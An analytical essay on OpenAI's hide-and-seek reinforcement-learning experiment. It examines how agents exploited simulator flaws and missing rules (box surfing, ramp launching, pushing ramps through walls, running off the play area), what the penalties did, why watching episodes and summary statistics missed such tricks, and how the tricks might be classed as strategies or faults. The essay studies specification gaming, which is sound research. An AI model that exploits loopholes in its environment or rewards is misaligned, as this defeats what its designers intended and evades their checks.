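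The box stays in front of the hider while the hider holds it, so the hider presumably faces a pursuing seeker and moves backward to keep the box between them. The box also blocks the hider's view of the seeker, but the hider doesn't need much information to run directly away.

The box shields a hider better as the hider runs farther from the seeker. Suppose the box works like a flat screen 1 meter wide, held 1 meter in front of the hider's center. A seeker directly behind the screen and 5 meters from the hider has to move 2.5 meters sideways to see past its edge. At 20 meters, the seeker has to move 10 meters.

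A seeker that catches up can go around the box. Dragging a box slows the hider down, but the preparation phase gives it a long head start. Suppose the hider drags the box in a straight line at speed *u* from the first step, and a seeker follows from the same spot at a higher speed *v* once it can move. By the end of the episode, the hider has traveled for 240 steps and the seeker for 144. The seeker fails to catch up if 240*u* is at least 144*v*, so the hider needs only 60% of the seeker's speed. If it moves that fast and keeps the box between itself and the seeker, it gets the maximum of 144 points without building anything.

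Exterior walls would stop a hider from running away endlessly, and the main game has them in some episodes but not others. This may partly explain why endless running was rare. Hiders also usually had a good alternative, since forts worked well for much of training.

Baker and colleagues saw similar behavior when they made the training games less varied. In arenas without walls and with one agent per team, hiders learned to run away and use boxes as movable shields, and the agents got through only two stages instead of six. With one to three agents per team, still without walls, they got through four.

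Team size probably matters because a box covers only one direction. Two seekers can approach from different sides, and every hider on a larger team needs cover. It is unclear whether the hiders in these reduced games left the 18-meter square or were penalized for doing so. They may have used the same trick inside the boundary.

Running away can also stop the agents from learning anything further. Seekers learned to use ramps because hiders were sitting in forts, and a hider that keeps moving leaves them no fort to climb into. Other things can stop the progression too. When Baker and colleagues also fixed the starting positions, the agents again got through only two stages, and the researchers report no running with boxes in that case.

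### What a penalty of ten points does

To stop agents from running away, the main game penalizes them with a reward of −10 if they go outside an 18-meter square. Baker and colleagues describe this as going "too far outside of the play area", so an agent may be able to go some distance outside the play area before it is penalized.

The effect of the 10-point penalty depends heavily on whether an agent loses the points once or at every step it spends outside. A hider scores 2 points more per step when it is hidden than when it is seen, so it can recover a single penalty with five extra hidden steps, but if the penalty applies at every step, it loses 10 points for every 2 it gains.

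The table compares a hider that spends all 144 scoring steps outside and unseen with one that stays inside and is in view throughout. The comparison assumes that the penalty is added to the ordinary reward.

| Rule for going outside | Runs away, never seen | Stays inside, always seen |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +144 | −144 |
| 10 points, once | +134 | −144 |
| 10 points at every step | −1,296 | −144 |

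Running away is almost as good with a single −10 penalty as with no penalty, but a penalty at every step makes it far worse than the worst result a hider can get by staying inside. This is still true if the −10 replaces the ordinary reward instead of being added to it, since a hider who runs away then finishes with −1,440.

Baker and colleagues don't specify whether the penalty applies once or at every step, but every step is much more likely. They call the −10 a "reward", the same word they use for the +1 and −1 that agents get at each step. To penalize an agent only once, the game would also have to track which agents had already been penalized. And a single penalty would do little to confine agents to a reasonable space, which is the purpose they give.

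Even with a penalty at every step, a short trip outside can be worthwhile. A hider loses 10*k* points for *k* steps outside and gains 2 points for each step the team is hidden instead of in view, so the trip is worthwhile if it adds more than 5*k* hidden steps. For example, a three-step dash around the end of a wall loses 30 points, but if it keeps the team hidden for 20 more steps, the hider gains 40 points, for a net gain of 10. Only 144 steps count, so a trip of 29 steps or more always loses points.

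The penalty applies to both hiders and seekers. The wording suggests that only the agent that goes outside is penalized, although teammates share the ordinary reward. A hider that left the square to help its teammates would still lower the team's total reward. If one of three hiders is in view and can get out of sight only by leaving, doing so gains each of the three 2 points per step, or 6 in total, but the hider outside loses 10. The team therefore loses 4 points per step.

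A penalty for leaving the play area, unlike a wall around every arena, let the researchers keep some arenas open. This was an advantage because they found that varying the walls, the boxes and the number of agents helped new strategies emerge. They don't give this as their reason for choosing a penalty.

Another way to keep hiders from leaving is to reward them for staying. Baker and colleagues tried this in a game with food, although their aim was to see whether hiders would change where they built their forts. The arena had no outer walls, and hiders earned extra points for eating food that kept reappearing at random places in a central square. They could eat only while the whole team was hidden. When the square's sides were one-fifth as long as the game area's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the square. When the sides were one-quarter as long, the hiders ignored the food and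 built a small fort for themselves. So food could influence where hiders built, but only if the fort required was not too large.

### Getting rid of the ramps

In ramp removal, hiders "abuse contact physics and remove ramps from the play area", according to the caption in Packt Hub's copy. This goes further than ramp defense, because seekers can still run up a ramp that is only locked.

Hiders are rewarded indirectly for removing ramps, because without a ramp seekers can't climb into a fort, surf or launch themselves. In the earlier surfing example, a seeker had the hiders in view from step 181 onward, so each hider finished with 24 points. If the hiders had removed the ramps and the fort had held, each would have finished with 144 points, 120 more.

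Removing the ramps may also take less work than surf defense. A lone hider with two ramps to remove has 48 steps of the preparation phase for each, compared with fewer than nine per object if it has to lock eleven boxes and ramps. Hiders also lose nothing by removing the ramps, because they don't need them for their forts. They have to remove both, because a seeker can climb or surf with just one.

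The caption doesn't specify how the ramps got out. They could have gone over or through a wall, or through the floor. OpenAI's phrase "contact physics" doesn't identify the error. The following possibilities are inferences from the rules of the game.

Steady pushing is unlikely to get a ramp through a wall. With the illustrative numbers used for launching, an agent leaning on a wall sinks in by less than 2 millimeters. Swinging the ramp is more likely to work. When a hider grabs a ramp and turns, the far end of the ramp moves fastest. If the hider turns at 3 radians per second and the far end is 2 meters away, that end moves at 6 m/s. It travels 6 centimeters in a physics step of 0.01 seconds, so it can be well inside a wall before the engine responds. The force that separates the ramp from the wall could then throw the ramp clear.

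Hiders could also create conflicting physical constraints. If two hiders hold the same ramp and pull it against a wall, the engine has to satisfy both grabs and the contact with the wall, and it may have to let the ramp sink into the wall. Locking might make this worse, because a lock fixes an object wherever it is at that moment, possibly while it overlaps a wall or a box. When a hider unlocked the ramp, the engine could then push the two bodies apart.

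Hiders could drag a ramp out of an arena without outer walls, so they would not need to exploit contact physics there. Exploiting it would help them where a wall was in the way. It would also let them force a ramp out without crossing the boundary themselves, which matters if crossing carries a 10-point penalty.

### Why a penalty on agents doesn't protect the ramps

The main game's penalty depends on where the agents are. Under the rule that Baker and colleagues describe, a hider that stays inside the square isn't penalized for sending a ramp over the boundary, and the ramp isn't brought back.

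The penalty may even help the hiders. A seeker that goes outside to get the ramp back loses points for every step it spends there. Ten steps outside would lose it 100 points. Each extra step with a hider in view gains it 2 points, so it would need 50 of them to break even. It also has to get the ramp to the fort in time to use it. Fetching a ramp from even a short way outside the square may therefore lose a seeker more points than it gains.

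Hiders may also have been able to carry ramps out without a penalty. If the zero reward that OpenAI describes for the preparation phase also cancels the penalty, a hider can take a ramp across an open boundary and return by step 97 without being penalized. Seekers can move only after that, when the penalty certainly applies, so they would be penalized for going after the ramp. Baker and colleagues don't explain how the game combines the two rules.

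Researchers can close this gap by also penalizing agents for taking objects out of the play area. The simpler quadrant game does this by giving both hiders and seekers a negative reward if they leave the environment or bring an object outside it. Baker and colleagues don't report the size of the penalty.

If the penalty is 10 points for every step an object is outside, a hider that removes a ramp during preparation loses 1,440 points over the 144 scoring steps. It can gain at most 288 points by staying hidden instead of being seen throughout, because each hidden step is worth 2 points more than a seen one. Any penalty above 2 points per step would therefore make the trick unprofitable. If the 10-point penalty applied only once, the hider would recover it after five extra hidden steps.

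A rule against moving objects out of the play area also has to specify which agents to penalize. It's easy to check whether a ramp is outside the boundary but harder to determine which agent put it there, especially if it flew out after a collision. The simplest solution is to penalize every agent. Seekers would then lose points for something hiders did, which seems unfair, but hiders would still have no reason to do it. If the rule penalized only an agent holding the object, a hider could avoid the penalty by letting go just before the ramp crossed the boundary.

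Hiders in the quadrant game have a strong reason to get rid of the only ramp, which they can't lock. Because the rules penalized removing it, they brought it into their room instead. The researchers don't say why they added the penalty. They may have seen hiders removing ramps, or they may have wanted to keep a small environment tidy.

Baker and colleagues mention no penalty for objects leaving the play area in the main game. OpenAI builds the main, quadrant and food games from the same program with different settings, so using the penalty in the main game too would probably have been easy. It might have had side effects, since hiders in ramp defense take the ramps to the edge of the play area and could easily push one across the line by accident.

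### Trapping the seekers in a corner

Another experiment gives some idea of how a boundary penalty affects learning. In the food-protection game, the seekers try to collect 50 food pellets scattered over a central square, and the hiders try to stop them but don't have to hide. Each pellet gives every seeker 3 points and takes 3 from every hider.

Three hiders and two seekers play in a walled arena with seven elongated boxes. Only the hiders can move during the first 100 of the 200 steps. Both teams can then move for 40 steps, and only the seekers can move for the last 60. After the first 100 steps, hiders also get −1 when they are too close to the wall. Baker and colleagues added this penalty to keep them near the food.

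The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues, who had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible, call the behavior "completely surprising to us". The seekers couldn't move themselves, but the game still allowed others to move them. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance. Once the seekers were in place, the third hider quickly fetched a box and closed the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes to make the trap more secure.

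Trapping the seekers is a much better use of the boxes than building a fort. The food square is two-thirds as wide as the arena, so its perimeter is 8/3 of the arena's width. To enclose it with seven boxes end to end, each box would have to be about 38% as long as the arena is wide. A trap in a corner needs boxes on only two sides because the walls provide the other two. If the seekers never get out, they collect nothing and the hiders finish with zero, the best score hiders can get.

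The researchers tried three versions of the wall penalty. In all three, hiders learned to trap the seekers, but the details and the amount of training differed.

| When hiders pay for being near the wall | Training samples needed | What the hiders did |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ | Built the trap with one hider inside it |
| After preparation | 7 × 10¹⁰ | Pushed the seekers into the corner, then got out |
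| Throughout the episode | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | Stayed near the center and pushed the seekers with an elongated box |

If a sample is one time step, these figures correspond to about 175 million, 350 million and 700 million episodes.

The changes in behavior make sense given the scores. If the penalty applies at every step, a hider that stays in the corner after preparation loses 100 points by the end, as much as if the seekers had eaten 33 pellets. A hider still there when the hiders freeze at step 141 loses at least 60 points because it can't leave. Without a penalty, a hider loses no points by staying inside the trap. When the penalty applies from the start, a hider loses points even while pushing a seeker into the corner, and a long box lets it push from farther away.

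The penalty probably slowed learning because hiders lost points for going near the wall before they had learned to benefit from it. A hider that pushes a seeker most of the way to a corner and then lets it escape loses points even though it came close to a good strategy. Training then discourages the early attempts from which hiders could have learned the full strategy. But Baker and colleagues give only one figure for each version, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

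## When do the tricks appear, how were they noticed, and has anyone reproduced them?

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found out what their agents had learned largely by watching them play. The researchers expect this to become intractable as environments grow, and even in hide-and-seek it works well only for common behavior. If agents use a trick in 1% of episodes, someone who watches 20 random episodes has an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need to watch about 300 for a 95% chance. A trick that turns up once in 100,000 episodes would happen thousands of times in a run of nearly 500 million episodes, but the researchers could easily miss it.

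### What the statistics could show

In each episode, the researchers also measured the farthest that any box and any ramp moved, and counted how many of each were locked. They did this for the preparation phase and for the whole game. Several new strategies coincided with a change in these numbers.

| New strategy | What changed |
|---|---|
| Fort building | Agents moved and locked boxes much more during preparation |
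| Ramp use | Ramps moved more after preparation |
| Box surfing | Boxes moved slightly more after preparation |
| Surf defense | Agents locked more boxes during preparation |

Surfing barely registered because the statistic measures only how far a box travels. A box that a seeker rides for five meters counts the same as one dragged that far. Averaging also dilutes the effect of occasional rides. In a hypothetical case where the farthest-moving box normally travels 2 meters after preparation, and one episode in ten now includes a 9-meter ride, the average rises only to 2.7 meters. Someone who saw that rise on a graph would have no particular reason to think that seekers were standing on the boxes.

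The same numbers would be less useful for detecting the other tricks. Hiders who force a ramp out of the play area move it a long way during preparation, but so do hiders who drag it to the edge and lock it. The count of locked ramps might distinguish the two, since hiders don't need to lock a ramp that is already outside. Endless running should produce a lot of box movement in the episodes where it happens, but if those episodes are rare, the average would hardly change.

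Reward was no better as a signal, because both teams can change strategy without changing the balance between them. Skill ratings such as Elo, which comes from chess, solve part of this problem by comparing a policy with its earlier versions. A policy rated 100 points above an older one should score about 64% against it. But the rating would be the same whether the seekers had learned to surf or had become faster at dragging ramps. Baker and colleagues object that neither Elo nor TrueSkill, a similar system, distinguishes a new skill from an improvement in an old one.

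The researchers proposed a set of five tests as a more systematic way to measure progress. They took a trained agent and trained it further on a new task, such as finding a box in a six-room building, locking it and returning to the starting point. On that task, agents from the surf-defense stage did 20% better than agents from the first stage. On the tasks that required moving objects, however, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones. The researchers think this is because the agents' skills are entangled and hard to reuse. The tests therefore measured something about memory and navigation, but they would not have revealed surfing either.

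The researchers would have had to think of surfing before they could write a statistic for it. Such a statistic would be easy to write and could count the steps in which a seeker is above the floor and holding the object beneath it.

### The conditions that led to surfing

Surfing appeared in all three runs of the main game. The agents also reached all six stages when each had its own network parameters instead of sharing one set, although this took more training.

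Baker and colleagues then tested how much the variety of the training games mattered by keeping the batch size constant and making the games progressively more uniform.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | random | 6 |
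| 1–3 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | random | random | none | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | random | none | 2, with boxes as movable shields |
| 1 | 7 | fixed | fixed | none | 2 |

The walls made the largest difference. The first three rows differ from the next three only in their walls, and removing the walls eliminated two stages in the first pair and four in each of the others. With random walls, surfing still appeared with a fixed team size, a fixed number of boxes and fixed box shapes.

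The researchers present this as evidence that randomization helps new strategies emerge. That may be right, but the table compares random walls with no walls, so the difference could come from having walls at all rather than from varying them. Walls change the game because hiders can build against them. A version with the same walls in every episode, and everything else as in the main game, would separate the two explanations. The quadrant game has fixed interior walls, but it differs from the main game in too many other ways to serve as that test.

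It is also unclear why surfing disappeared in the fourth row, where agents still learned ramp defense. Hiders without walls may have put more boxes into their forts, leaving fewer loose ones for seekers to ride, or surfing might have appeared with more training. Surfing had no purpose in the two rows with movable shields, since hiders who keep moving leave no fort to break into.

In the second and third rows, all six stages appeared with a single hider, so a lone hider can learn to lock boxes against surfing. A strategy counts as having emerged even if it often fails, so the hider may still often run out of time.

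Training could take far more episodes if the researchers changed the minimum number of elongated boxes or gave each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team. Baker and colleagues don't explain either effect. Long boxes presumably make forts easier to build because a hider needs fewer of them to close a gap. A team lock lets any hider release a box that a teammate locked in the wrong place, which may not be possible with individual locks.

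Network design also affected how quickly the agents progressed. Hide-and-seek agents use self-attention, which relates objects to one another before combining information about them. A simpler network that processed each object separately and then pooled the results needed more episodes to reach ramp defense, but slightly less real time because each calculation took less compute. The critic's access to the complete game state mattered more. Without it, the agents stopped at ramp use and never reached the situation in which surfing is useful.

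OpenAI's own variations on the game suggest that surfing is harder for agents to learn than the earlier strategies. In one version with food, the agents again went through the first four stages, but Baker and colleagues describe no further ones.

### How much training was needed

The paper gives its most detailed training figures for ramp defense, not surfing. Agents needed 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, to reach ramp defense with the default batch size of 64,000 and a network of 1.6 million parameters. A frame here is one time step, since the totals give about 240 frames per episode and an episode lasts 240 steps. Each batch contains 64,000 chunks of ten consecutive steps, or 640,000 steps, about as many as one agent experiences in 2,700 episodes.

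Runs with batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000 did not reach ramp defense. Baker and colleagues write that these runs "never converged", but longer runs might have succeeded. A batch size of 32,000 was enough for ramp defense. It is unknown whether that would also be enough for surfing, because there is no comparable test.

The figure of 132.3 million episodes doesn't match the paper's own account of the stages, which puts ramp defense at about 110 million. The difference of about 22 million episodes is less than six hours of training. The smaller figure is a sum of round numbers, which probably mark when each behavior became visible. The larger one measures how long agents needed to reach the stage, and they may have needed some time to get from their first attempts to a settled strategy. The two figures may also come from different runs. By either figure, surfing appeared much later, at 380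 million episodes, roughly 250 to 270 million after ramp defense.

### The tricks without a date

The other tricks have no episode counts. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, reports that endless running appeared in the first builds of the environment, when the play area had no boundary. According to this account, the hiders grabbed a wall, ran backward behind it forever and always won, until the researchers added walls and a penalty.

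This would make endless running the earliest of the tricks in the project's history, though not necessarily early in any training run. It also fits OpenAI's remark that the team learned lessons on the way to the final result. But some details conflict with OpenAI's descriptions. According to OpenAI's caption, hiders did this in rare cases and took a box. The walls in the published game don't move, so the "wall" was probably an elongated box. Dharna and colleagues also describe a penalty that depends on how far outside an agent goes, whereas Baker and colleagues give a flat −10. The early builds may have had different rules, or the story may have changed a little in the retelling.

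The same account adds that hiders removed a ramp by pushing it at just the right angle into a corner of the play space, which sent it through the wall. OpenAI's caption has only the phrase about contact physics, and Dharna and colleagues insert the rest in brackets. The detail may well be firsthand, because they contacted some of the researchers behind their stories, and Jeff Clune, a co-author of the collection, had commented on the OpenAI paper before it came out. It is also physically plausible. A ramp pushed into a corner presses against two walls at once, so the engine has more conflicting contacts to resolve than at a flat wall.

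### Attempts to rebuild the game

No later work on OpenAI's game appears to report box surfing, ramp launching or ramp removal. This is weak evidence about whether the tricks would recur, because nobody outside OpenAI seems to have published a full training run of the main game.

The notes released with OpenAI's code explain how to build the environments and replay several saved policies, but not how to train new ones. The example command replays a policy for the quadrant game, where surfing never appeared. OpenAI tested the code on Python 3.6 and two operating systems, and no longer updates it. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to get this old software working and supply their own large-scale training system.

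In January 2021, a user of OpenAI's code repository started a support project for anyone who wanted to work with its environments. In May 2024, another user asked, "Can anyone reproduce the hide-and-seek training code for this environment?" The question is still listed as an open issue.

Some projects with similar names use different games. In *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019), one hider and one seeker can only move and turn, so neither can surf on objects. *A High-Throughput Compute-Efficient POMDP Hide-And-Seek-Engine (HASE) for Multi-Agent Operations* (2026) simulates operations such as search and rescue, with up to 20 searchers.

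*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a reproduction. It trained two hiders and one seeker in a reduced quadrant game with one box, one ramp and episodes of 80 steps. Yi Wu, a co-author, was also one of the seven researchers on the original project. The agents went through the first four stages, and the paper's method needed half as many samples as ordinary self-play with the same learning algorithm.

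Their method saves time by starting many episodes partway through. Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a version of rock-paper-scissors that rewards a player only for winning *n* rounds in a row. A player choosing at random wins each round with probability 1/3, so it needs about 3*ⁿ* attempts to earn one reward, or 59,049 for ten rounds. If training starts at the last round and works backward, each round takes about the same amount of practice, so the total grows only in proportion to *n*. In hide-and-seek, the useful starting points aren't known in advance, so the program stores situations that agents have already been in and favors those where its estimates of future reward are changing quickly or differ from each other. While seekers were learning to use ramps, for example, it often started them close to a wall.

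The method seems well suited to surfing, which also requires a long sequence of actions before any reward. Episodes could start with a seeker already on a loose box, then beside a ramp with a box nearby, and so on back to the normal start. But surfing was unlikely to appear in this version because the hiders blocked the door with the only box and locked the box in place, so the seeker had nothing to ride.

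Chen and colleagues used reward to identify the stages. The hiders' average reward fell to about −20 while the seeker chased them, rose to about 30 when they built forts, dipped to about 25 when the seeker learned to use the ramp, and reached 40 with ramp defense. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's warning about reward, because Chen and colleagues already knew which four strategies to expect and in what order, so they could match each change in reward to a strategy. Without that knowledge, the dip of about 5 points for ramp use could have been mistaken for a temporary setback.

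### Faster simulation

In principle, a full reproduction now takes much less computing time. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of hide-and-seek rebuilt in Madrona, an engine that runs thousands of copies of a game at once on one graphics processor. With three hiders and two seekers, it simulated 1.9 million steps per second on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, around 270 times faster than OpenAI's released code, which managed about 6,900 on a 32-thread desktop processor.

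Shacklett and colleagues estimate that one such card could run the whole experiment's 115 billion steps in about a day and a half. That step count matches the 480 million episodes that *Ready or Not* gives for the full run, at 240 steps each. In preliminary tests, simulation took 54% of the running time and learning took the rest. The following table applies these figures to each milestone, assuming that agents would need as many episodes as they did at OpenAI.

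| Milestone | Episodes | Steps | Simulation only | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort building | 25 million | 6 billion | 0.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| Ramp use | 100 million | 24 billion | 3.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Box surfing | 380 million | 91 billion | 13 hours | 25 hours |
| Whole run | 480 million | 115 billion | 17 hours | 31 hours |

Shacklett and colleagues expect the first forts and ramp use in under four hours. On these figures, that estimate seems to exclude learning time, although their estimate for the whole run includes it. Either way, box surfing should appear after about a day on one GPU, compared with roughly four days on OpenAI's cluster.

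But this is a projection, because Shacklett and colleagues measured the simulator's speed and did not report that agents had reached any of the stages. They also refer to seven stages, while OpenAI's paper has six. Very large batches might change how many episodes the agents need, a point Shacklett and colleagues make about training in general.

Madrona would be a useful place to test the tricks because it has its own physics code instead of MuJoCo. Surfing depends mainly on the rules for moving and grabbing, so seekers should be able to surf in a port that copies those rules, including the push that still works when a seeker is off the ground. Ramp removal depends on how an engine resolves contacts, so it might vanish in Madrona or take another form. Launching might or might not carry over. If seekers still flew off ramps at about the same height, that would support the explanation that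 an ordinary ramp turns a strong push into upward motion. If they stopped, MuJoCo's contact calculations would be the more likely cause.

### Agents that already know what a ramp is

*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, describes the most recent version of the game, in which a pretrained AI model controls both one hider and one seeker. The hider prepares the scene and then hands control to the seeker. Each sees the world through generated first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the agents review what they did and write down lessons for the next round. Unlike in earlier versions, they improve through these notes instead of through changes to a network.

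Hiders built a shelter by round 4, within 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to climb over a wall by round 10, within 50. In one game, a seeker's first leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The report's other highlighted example is a hider blocking an entrance with a movable panel, and none of these behaviors is one of the unexpected tricks.

The abstract contrasts learning in four rounds with the "millions" that conventional reinforcement learning needs, and calls this a substantial gain in efficiency, though the body of the report correctly says that the numbers are not a direct comparison of sample efficiency. OpenAI's agents started with random networks and had to learn what happens when they push a box, while the pretrained agents already had general knowledge of shelters and ramps. The pretrained model may also have learned about OpenAI's experiment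 from its training data, in which case the agents were partly reusing strategies that others had already discovered.

This kind of knowledge probably helps much less with box surfing. To discover it, an agent has to stand on a box, grab that box and try to move. OpenAI's agents had no prior knowledge suggesting that this would fail, and they had hundreds of millions of episodes in which to try it. A pretrained agent with only fifty games and some general knowledge of how boxes behave has little reason to try it.

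## Which tricks did OpenAI treat as strategy, which as faults, and on what grounds?

Baker and colleagues treat box surfing as a strategy in their results and as a fault in their closing discussion. In the results it is the fifth of six stages, and they offer it as evidence that competition kept producing new strategies after the game had seemed finished. In the discussion they write that agents were very skilled at exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and their first example is seekers surfing on boxes without touching the ground. The other examples are hiders running away behind boxes and agents exploiting errors in the physics simulation. The researchers call all of these "unwanted behaviors" and want future work to find ways of building environments without them.

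The blog post also treats surfing as both a strategy and an exploit. OpenAI lists it among the six strategies, then groups it with endless running, ramp removal and ramp launching under the heading "Surprising behaviors". OpenAI introduces that group by remarking that agents often exploit the environment or the physics engine "in an unintended way". The tweet that The Sociable reproduced combines both descriptions in one sentence, saying that the agents develop six strategies and counterstrategies, "ultimately" using tools to break the simulated physics. The tweet probably refers to surfing, since that is the last attacking stage and the one that departs most plainly from real physics.

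Some retellings separate strategies from glitches more neatly. Benson describes surfing as part of the contest between the teams, then turns to "glitches" and gives ramp removal as his example. None of OpenAI's published accounts makes that distinction or gives a criterion for making one.

| Trick | Team | What it exploits | Who countered it | How OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | Seekers | Agents can push themselves while off the floor, and can grab a box beneath them | Hiders, by locking every box | Stage 5 of six; also an unwanted behavior and a surprising one |
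| Ramp launching | Seekers | A strong push up a slope, perhaps with help from contact errors | Nobody on record | Surprising behavior |
| Endless running | Hiders | No cost for leaving the play area | The designers, with a 10-point penalty | Unwanted behavior and surprising behavior |
| Ramp removal | Hiders | Contact physics | Nobody on record in the main game | "Abuse" of contact physics, under surprising behaviors |

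For the last row, Benson adds that the agents pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles, a detail missing from OpenAI's caption. His article dates from the month of the release, so it supports the later account by Dharna and colleagues, in which a ramp went through the wall at a corner.

### Five possible criteria

One possible test is whether the designers foresaw the trick. Technology Decisions reports that the researchers expected all of the first four stages, while Quanta Magazine makes the slightly weaker claim that none of them came as a surprise. Under either account, all four tricks in the table count as faults by this test, so it gives no reason to treat surfing differently from ramp removal.

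Judging behaviors by whether the designers foresaw them would also class some legitimate strategies as faults. Nobody could have planned for hiders to lock boxes against surfing before anyone knew surfing was possible, yet surf defense uses the lock for its obvious purpose. In the food-protection game, the researchers were completely surprised when hiders shut the immobile seekers in a corner, but they report this as an impressive strategy. Foreseeing a behavior doesn't make it acceptable either. After the team had seen hiders run away with boxes, it could foresee that they would do so again, and it responded with a penalty.

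One test is whether a trick obeys real physics. Box surfing fails because nobody can glide across a room on a crate by pushing it while standing on it. Ramp removal also fails if the ramp passes through a solid wall. Ramp launching may pass, since skateboarders leave ramps at speed, but OpenAI never published the measurements needed to settle the question. Endless running easily passes, since anyone can pick up a board and run off behind it.

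By this criterion, the trick that the designers penalized is acceptable and the one that they counted as a stage is a fault. The criterion also fits the ordinary strategies poorly. Ramp defense and surf defense depend on the agents' lock, which has no more basis in real physics than the push that drives a surfing seeker. It fixes a heavy box in place at once, with no bolt or brace, and no seeker can shift the box however hard it pushes. The researchers designed this lock, though they did not design surfing, so they plainly did not object to unrealistic physics as such.

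Surfing and ramp removal show that the simulation was less realistic than Quanta Magazine suggests. The magazine says the simulator prevented real-world impossibilities, such as agents walking through walls, and describes the game as a setting with real-world rules.

**Opponents can counter the trick within the rules.** Hiders countered box surfing by locking the boxes, which they had been able to do since the first episode. They can counter ramp launching by locking the ramps far from their fort, which they had learned to do in stage 4 for other reasons. Seekers can do much less against the hiders' two tricks. A hider that runs away during the preparation phase needs only 60% of a seeker's speed to stay ahead until the episode ends. A hider can also remove the ramps before the seekers are able to move, which leaves the seekers with nothing to climb.

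This separates surfing and launching from running and removal, which is fairly close to how OpenAI treated them. OpenAI counted surfing as a stage, penalized running, and used the word "abuse" for removal. Its caption for launching is neutral.

If a move counts as a fault because opponents can't counter it, some of the accepted strategies are faults too. Seekers never found a way past surf defense when the hiders locked every box and built a sound fort. They also had no counter in the quadrant game when the hiders pulled the only ramp indoors and blocked the doors.

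Whether a trick seems to have an answer also depends on when the run is stopped. Hiders took roughly 70 million episodes to answer surfing, so someone who stopped the run at 400 million episodes would have seen no defense against it. The test could instead be whether an answer exists, even if the agents haven't found it, but people are bad at judging this. The researchers mistakenly thought that seekers had no answer to ramp defense.

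One possible test is whether a trick keeps the contest about hiding and seeking. Surfing and launching pass, because in both the seeker is trying to get a better view of the hiders. Endless running is harder to classify. A hider that keeps a box between itself and a seeker is still hiding, and Baker and colleagues list using boxes as movable shields among the strategies that agents reached in the reduced arenas without walls. In the main game, however, the running hider leaves the area where the game is supposed to happen, and OpenAI added the penalty for leaving the play area for the same kind of reason.

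Ramp removal passes this test, though somewhat awkwardly. The hiders still hide in a fort and the seekers still look for them, but with fewer ramps available.

**It looks like a skill that humans would recognize.** Baker and colleagues want training methods that produce "human-relevant" skills, so this criterion is close to their aims. But whether a behavior meets it depends on how one describes the behavior. Ramp removal can be described as taking away the other side's ladder, which is an old and sensible precaution, or as forcing a wedge through a solid wall by hitting it at the right angle, which is not a human skill. Box surfing is similarly ambiguous, because it is named after a sport in which a wave supplies the push, and the seeker has no wave.

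### Locking a ramp and getting rid of it

Ramp defense and ramp removal show that a behavior's purpose helps little in classifying it as a strategy or a fault. In both, hiders use the preparation phase to stop seekers from bringing a ramp to the fort. The incentive is also the same, since hiders score only by staying out of sight.

Ramp defense can also have the same result as removing ramps from the arena. Seekers can still climb a ramp that hiders have locked at the edge of the play area, which is how surfing became possible. But if hiders have taken the ramp inside their fort, seekers can't use it until they get in. If removing ramps is a fault because it leaves seekers without tools, then taking them into the fort is a fault too.

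Moving a ramp through a wall differs from carrying it indoors and locking it because it depends on a failure in the environment. The designers put walls in the game to stop agents and objects from passing through.

In arenas without outer walls, however, even the methods for locking a ramp away and removing it are nearly the same. A hider that drags a ramp almost to the boundary and locks it there has reached stage 4. If it drags the ramp a little farther, it removes the ramp from play, apparently without breaking any rule of the main game.

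### What makes something a stage

Of the five criteria, the third, an answer from the opponents, best fits OpenAI's division between strategies and faults. It is also close to what the researchers were looking for. In their abstract, Baker and colleagues describe six phases of strategy, "each of which creates a new pressure for the opposing team to adapt".

That sentence explains how surfing can be both a stage and an unwanted behavior. A behavior is a stage if it changed what the other team, here the hiders, had to learn, and it is unwanted if the designers did not mean the environment to allow it. Surfing met both conditions. OpenAI's list of six stages is therefore not a list of legitimate strategies, and a reader who takes it as one will be puzzled by the discussion at the end of the paper.

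The definition is a little loose even as an account of stages. Surf defense put pressure on the seekers but led to no new strategy, and Baker and colleagues think the current game is unlikely to go beyond six stages. Endless running would also put pressure on the seekers, but it is not on the list because the designers penalized it and because seekers could learn to do very little about a hider that runs forever.

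### Leaving surfing in

The designers penalized running away but did not change the rules that allow box surfing. They have not explained why they treated the two differently. Judging by their results, it may be because running away cuts the sequence of stages short, while surfing restarted a contest that had apparently ended and led to a sixth stage.

Surfing also strengthened what the researchers could claim. Without it, they would have had only four stages, all of which they had more or less expected. The two that surprised them, surfing and the defense against it, are the best evidence in the paper that competition can lead agents to strategies their designers did not anticipate.

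The researchers also claim that the behavior is "physically grounded", meaning that it develops in a world with realistic mechanics. Baker told Benson that agents could learn complex skills "in a physically grounded simulation" with very little human supervision. That description fits dragging boxes and climbing ramps, but it doesn't fit the fifth stage, surfing, which cannot happen outside the simulator, or the sixth, which is a defense against surfing. So a third of the stages depend on an inaccuracy in the simulator, which the researchers acknowledge openly but a long way from the list of stages.

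### Two repairs and their costs

The two repairs below are derived from the rules of the game and do not appear in OpenAI's publications. The calculations use the same illustrative numbers as before: a 10-kilogram seeker that pushes with 150 newtons, a 20-kilogram box, a friction coefficient of 0.3 and gravity of 10 m/s².

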